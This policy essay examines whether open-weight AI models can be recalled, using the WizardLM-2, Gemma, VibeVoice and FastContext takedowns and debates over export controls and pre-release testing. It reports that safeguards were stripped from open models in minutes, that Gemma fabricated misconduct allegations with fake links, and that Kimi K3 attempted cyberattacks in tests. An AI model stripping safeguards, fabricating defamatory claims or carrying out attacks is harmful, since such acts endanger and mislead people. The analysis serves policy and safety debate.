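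Even a perfect recall would have left much of the model in circulation. The largest version was fine-tuned from Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, and people could still download Mixtral-8x22B.

### Gemma

Google's Gemma is a family of open-weight models that people could also try in AI Studio, a Google website for developers. In autumn 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, complained to Google's chief executive that Gemma had invented allegations of sexual misconduct against her and given links to fake news articles. At a Senate hearing, a Google representative had said that language models "will hallucinate", meaning they sometimes state falsehoods as fact. Blackburn replied, "Shut it down until you can control it."

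Senator Marsha Blackburn published her letter on 31 October, and a few hours later Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio. Google was vague about its reasons, but the removal appeared to be a response to the letter (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*). *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (Android Authority, 2025) confirmed that developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface. The weights also reportedly stayed available for download, so Google had only partly withdrawn the model. Three weeks later Blackburn wrote again to complain that the company had not given her a meaningful answer (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire*).

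Google said in its defence that it had not meant Gemma for consumers with factual questions. This raises the same difficulty as Tutt's "intended use", because Gemma would answer a factual question whether or not Google intended it to. Taking Gemma off a public website made such questions less likely but did not make the model more accurate. Blackburn had also asked what Google would do to remove the defamatory material from Gemma itself. Google could train a corrected version, but people with the old files would have to choose to replace them.

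### Later attempts to take down weights

Microsoft has since pulled at least three more models after publishing their weights. VibeVoice, which can generate up to 90 minutes of speech in as many as four voices, is the closest case to a safety recall. Microsoft released it on 25 August 2025. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) records the company's announcement on 5 September that it had removed the code after finding people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". The company didn't describe those uses, though it warns of impersonation and fraud on the same page. By then users had made a backup. In August 2026 a *VibeVoice* page on Hugging Face still offered the weights of a larger version, which the page's owner had copied from another user's copy. Microsoft's own page still linked to the weights of a smaller version.

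In mid-2026 Microsoft deleted FastContext, a small model that finds relevant files for a coding assistant, about two weeks after releasing it. A Hugging Face user, KikoCis, posted a copy as *FastContext-1.0-4B-SFT* under the slogan "you can't un-open-source". The file is 8 gigabytes, and KikoCis also offers compressed versions of about 2 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop. The takedown removed Microsoft's documentation and supporting code, which were much of what would help people use the model properly, but the weights stayed in circulation.

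Microsoft also removed Mage-Flow, an image generator, from Hugging Face around the end of July 2026. It had released the model on 22 July, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026). M-vdBerg, who had saved a copy, posted it as *Mage-Flow*. Neither uploader gives a safety reason for Microsoft's removals, so these two cases show how files survive but provide little evidence about dangerous models. Microsoft had released both models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone redistribute the files, so it probably had little legal ground to demand that the copies be removed. M-vdBerg still offers to take the copy down if a rights holder asks.

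A website can remove the files it hosts, but users may move them elsewhere. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models designed to recreate real people's likenesses, after pressure from payment processors. People had used the site to make pornography of others without their consent. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models, and users organised to save them. They moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

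The payment processors had pressured Civitai, much as Bernstein suggests they do with foreign companion bots, and Civitai complied. But the warning gave users time to make copies. Owners learn from public notice of an ordinary recall that they should stop using a product, but notice that a file will be removed can also prompt people to download it first.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a model that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks but left up similar models, including some by the same uploader, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. The company did not answer questions about why it had removed only that one.

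### Withdrawing a service and withdrawing a file

Withdrawing a hosted model also recalls it. Nobody outside Anthropic had a copy of Fable 5, so when the company stopped supplying it, there was nothing left to repair or disable. Published weights can be withdrawn but not recalled, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats this as a basic difference between open and closed models. The three main cases compare as follows on the four things a recall needs.

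| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | WizardLM-2 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed defect | No: the two sides disputed how serious the jailbreak was | No: a missed test, with no known fault | Partly: Google accepted that models make false statements, but said this was not Gemma's intended use |
| Responsible firm | Anthropic | Microsoft, using a Mistral AI model | Google |
| Way to reach the product | Yes, for every user | Only Microsoft's own download pages | Only Google's own services |
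| Remedy | A new classifier, which Anthropic installed for everyone | None for existing copies | None for existing copies |

The lack of an agreed definition of a defect is also a problem for hosted models. Traffic law specified how Waymo's cars should behave around a school bus, but no comparable rule sets how hard a model must be to jailbreak. Anthropic has started drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could discover it. The CPSC already weighs similar factors when it judges whether a product is defective. A shared scale would give a regulator a standard to cite, though companies with models on the market would have helped write it.

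Responsibility is also more complicated than the table suggests. Microsoft published WizardLM-2, but other people published the copies that survived, and OctoAI sold access to one. The CPSC's rules already give duties to distributors and retailers, and a recall law for open-weight models would have to decide whether to give duties to those who republish a model or sell access to it.

The contrast between hosted and open-weight models holds only while the developer keeps control of the hosted model's weights. If someone steals them, switching off the service has no effect on the stolen copy. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral AI's customers leaked a model that Mistral had not published, and it spread online much as WizardLM-2 did a few months later.

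Published weights are sometimes easier to restrict than the word "irreversible" implies. The largest WizardLM-2 model is too big for most home computers, so many people who wanted it needed a company like OctoAI to run it for them. Microsoft could have asked such companies to stop, and a government could have ordered those within its jurisdiction to do so. FastContext fits on a laptop, so the same approach would do almost nothing to restrict it.

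## Whether weights that cannot be recalled should be published

The argument for special caution over open weights is that a developer cannot reverse a mistaken release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them and pass them on indefinitely, and the developer cannot retrieve the copies. Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, say that open-weight models come with "no undo button". People can also fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot see what they do with it or cut off someone who uses it to do harm. A mistaken release therefore lasts for as long as people find the model useful, so a developer needs stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before launching a hosted service, where it could correct the mistake later.

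There is strong evidence that people can remove safeguards from open-weight models. In May 2026 the Financial Times used a free tool to strip them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered dangerous questions that the original had refused, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), which republished the story. The tool's creator said people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit, later tested 21 popular open-weight models and defeated the safeguards on all of them (University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026)). Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users can weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for an ordinary purpose.

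These tests show that an altered model will answer, but not that its answers would help a criminal much. That depends on the model's knowledge and abilities. People also jailbreak hosted models, but the developer can respond, as Anthropic did when it gave Fable 5 a new classifier.

### An illustration

A simple sum shows why the length of exposure matters. The numbers are invented.

Expected harm = chance of a serious flaw × harm per month × months of exposure

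Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw, and the flaw would cause 10 units of harm a month.

| Release | Months of exposure | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, shut off after one month | 1 | 0.05 × 10 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Open weights, in use for two years | 24 | 0.05 × 10 × 24 = 12 |
| Open weights, if a comparable open model would have appeared after three months anyway | 3 | 0.05 × 10 × 3 = 1.5 |

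The developer would have to reduce the chance of a serious flaw from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent to bring the 12 down to 0.5. In this sense, publishing weights requires stronger evidence. Two years is a reasonable assumption, since a copy of WizardLM-2 was still online 27 months after Microsoft deleted the original.

The sum leaves out a good deal:

- Harm may rise as people discover what a model can do, or fall as they find ways to protect themselves.
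- The developer of a hosted model may take much longer than a month to notice a flaw.
- A 5 percent chance of 240 units of harm has the same expected value as a certain 12, but a society might reasonably fear it more.
- Shutting off a hosted model hurts its harmless users.
- Openness has benefits, which last as long as the harms do.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) described some of those benefits in 2024. Open weights let people with fewer resources take part in AI research and development, and they reduce a few large companies' control of the market. Users can also run a model without sending private data to its developer. If these benefits were worth more than half a unit a month, they would outweigh the 12 units of expected harm over two years.

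### How much a release adds

The 1.5 in the table is the release's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. People who make this reply accept that the copies are permanent, but argue that a mistaken release does little lasting damage if something similar was already available or soon would be.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how hard marginal risk is to judge. British and American government testers had it attack a simulated corporate network, a task with 32 steps. On average it reached step 17, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards institute. An attacker with free use of the best US models would have gained little from K3, but attackers usually lack such access because the developers run classifiers and close accounts. K3's own safeguards did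 not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests. Comparing only the models' abilities therefore understates the risk that an open release adds, and other open-weight models are a better baseline.

The reply also has a weakness when many developers use it. If each points to a rival's model due in three months, each counts 1.5 units and none of them counts the 12. The three-month gap also depends partly on earlier releases, because rivals can study and build on published weights. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. This supports the claim that a single company's restraint achieves little, but it is also why they want common standards.

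### Limits on use after publication

A publisher cannot monitor or cut off the people who download its model, but other companies sometimes can. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but also focuses on the firms that provide access to models.

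Websites that host files and cloud companies that rent out computers are the obvious candidates. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. A computer needs to keep most of that in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed, so most users would have to rent machines from a company that could refuse them, as with the largest WizardLM-2 model.

Licence terms are weaker still. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models at all. A ban on new releases looks easier to enforce than a ban on use, because large developers are few and easy to identify.

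### Can a publisher disable downloaded copies?

A publisher cannot remotely switch off an ordinary weights file. It could supply a program that checks for permission over the internet before running the model, but whoever controls the computer can use a different program. If the publisher trained the model to work only with a password, people could try to remove that behaviour by fine-tuning, as they do with safeguards.

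In 2024 a group connected with Sentient, an open-source AI company, proposed OML, a format for models that people could download but would need the owner's permission to use. Their first practical version relies on fingerprints, which are secret questions that only the owner's model answers in a particular way. The owner can use them to show that a company is running the model without permission and could then sue, but the copy keeps working in the meantime.

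A publisher could also encrypt the weights so that they run only inside secure chips, and stop issuing keys if the model proved dangerous. But users could then no longer copy and change the model freely, so it would not be an open-weight model in the usual sense and would be closer to a hosted model running on the customer's premises.

No major open-weight developer is known to have used a technique that disables ordinary downloaded copies in 2025 or 2026. Microsoft evidently had no such technique for VibeVoice or FastContext.

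### Defences and obsolescence

Another reply is that even a permanent copy becomes less dangerous over time, because software companies patch the flaws it can exploit and people move to better models. If harm in the illustration started at 10 units a month and fell by a tenth each month, the expected harm over two years would be about 4.6 instead of 12, which is still about nine times the figure for the hosted model.

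Open weights can also speed up the defence. Truth on the Market argues that a mix of open and proprietary models lets defensive tools spread widely. Moonshot similarly argues that open weights help teams check old code that rarely gets a security review. The argument is most convincing for cyberattacks, where a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and fix it first. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software patch. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that societal preparedness, technical safeguards and new standards could together make such models safer.

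### Permanence as protection

Some users want a model that nobody can recall. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Palantir, a US defence contractor, urged customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate", according to an article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security. A hospital or foreign government that builds its systems on downloaded weights need not worry that a company will retire the model or that the US government will order it offline.

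Open weights protect users from being cut off because they cannot be recalled, which is also why a mistake in publishing them lasts. A recall scheme that could undo the mistake would also remove the protection. But users need only a good enough open model to be protected, so this benefit does not require developers to publish their most dangerous ones. Owning the weights does not guarantee independence either. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that China's strategy is to give the weights away, sell the technology around them and profit from the resulting dependence. Users who rent computers to run a very large model can also lose access to the computers.

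### Free speech

The US government may not be legally free to forbid a dangerous release, even if the release would be permanent. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm, but the State Department refused permission. He sued, and a federal district court held that his source code was speech and that the export restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint, or ban imposed before publication.

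Weights may be different from source code. A Lawfare article on the case argues that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute them. Programmers read source code to learn how something works, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. However, researchers do study weights and publish what they find.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and would build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme regardless. The Supreme Court has required film licensing schemes to provide a prompt decision and quick review by a court. Similar protections would slow an AI regulator slightly but would not prevent it from blocking a release. They also would not apply to a developer that chooses not to publish.

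### From monitoring to blocking

The US government considered the irreversibility argument in detail in 2024. NTIA's *Recommendations* accepted that harms from open models are "difficult to undo once the weights are released", and that restrictions work best if imposed before a capability first appears in an open-weight model. But the agency did not recommend any restrictions, because it found too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify them then or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and keep the option of restricting some later models.

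NTIA's plan depended on what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between when a capability first appears in a leading closed model and when it appears in an open one. Officials could watch closed models for an early warning of what people would soon be able to download. The plan is sensible if the runway is long enough to gather evidence and make a rule. According to the Irish Times, open models have historically caught up within six to twelve months, which is not much time to do both.

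The Trump administration was at first friendlier to open weights. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the United States should export open-weight models rather than ban them (Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025)). Open-weight models have not been subject to export licensing because nobody can contain them after publication, according to Tech Policy Press, and the government is not currently enforcing the licensing rule for closed weights either.

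Kimi K3 turned the mood against open weights. By late July 2026 the US administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them, and Beijing was apparently considering its own limits on exporting open weights (Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). The American move was meant largely to protect investment in US models and was only partly a response to the safety argument. More than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights.

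US policy is unsettled. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that in October the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing new models, and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Congress has not passed any of the bills that would let a regulator block a release.

In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source website software Drupal, calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting an open-weight release, but he would rarely restrict one. He would let a government block a model only if it had clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other existing tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By catastrophic he means mass casualties or something comparable, which excludes ordinary fraud. A ban fails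 the test if people would get the same thing from another country. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed this line, though he thought one eventually would.

Özcan and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer. They propose tiers of openness, in which a developer publishes weights only when there is credible evidence that it can manage the risks, and otherwise restricts access or withholds the model. Buytaert, by contrast, would publish when the evidence is unclear, so the practical difference between the two approaches depends on how often that happens. Both lead to publication for a small model that is weaker than others already online. They lead to different decisions for a model that is more capable than any earlier open release, where tests are hardest to interpret and a mistake would do the most harm.

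Buytaert once wanted something like an FDA for software, but now prefers the way governments regulate cars. Carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and other rules cover drivers and even bars. He changed his mind because an intended use is hard to define, a problem Tutt's proposal also faces. But self-certification is easier to accept for cars because NHTSA can order a recall if the maker was wrong. Open weights cannot be recalled, so more of the checking has to come before release.

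An article in Just Security suggests a position between the two, under which every model, open or closed, would have to pass safety assessments before entering the market. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also supported mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, and has called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

### What developers do before they publish

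In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Because other people would be able to fine-tune the models, OpenAI's researchers did so first. They trained one version, with access to a web browser, to be as capable as possible at biology tasks relevant to weapons, and another to be as capable as possible at hacking challenges. Both did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was available. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to publish the weights.

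This is a much better test for an open-weight model than asking whether the original refuses bad requests, because it assumes that the safeguards will fail. But its results can become outdated, since OpenAI used the best methods it had in 2025 and anyone who keeps the weights can try methods developed by 2028.

OpenAI also removed dangerous material from the training data, hoping the model would have less to reveal once its safeguards were gone. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute found that models trained without dangerous biology material resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it to them. The models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that removing the material could also leave a model "naive" and unable to recognise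 malicious requests.

Moonshot tried a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. The company noticed that its models got better at hacking as it trained them further. It traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in a later stage of training, and removed both before the open release. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes a later test that required models to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained with the security material and tasks left in solved 90.5 percent of the test problems, and the released model solved 81 percent.

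The cut was modest, and Moonshot still published a model far better at hacking than the earlier K3, which had solved only 33.3 percent. But the cut did affect marginal risk. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent (Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the cut took K3.1 Pro from above that model to below it.

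Moonshot says that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But the developers of those models can still cut off an attacker, and Moonshot cannot. The 81 percent figure is for the model as released, and people who download it can fine-tune it on the kind of security material that Moonshot removed.
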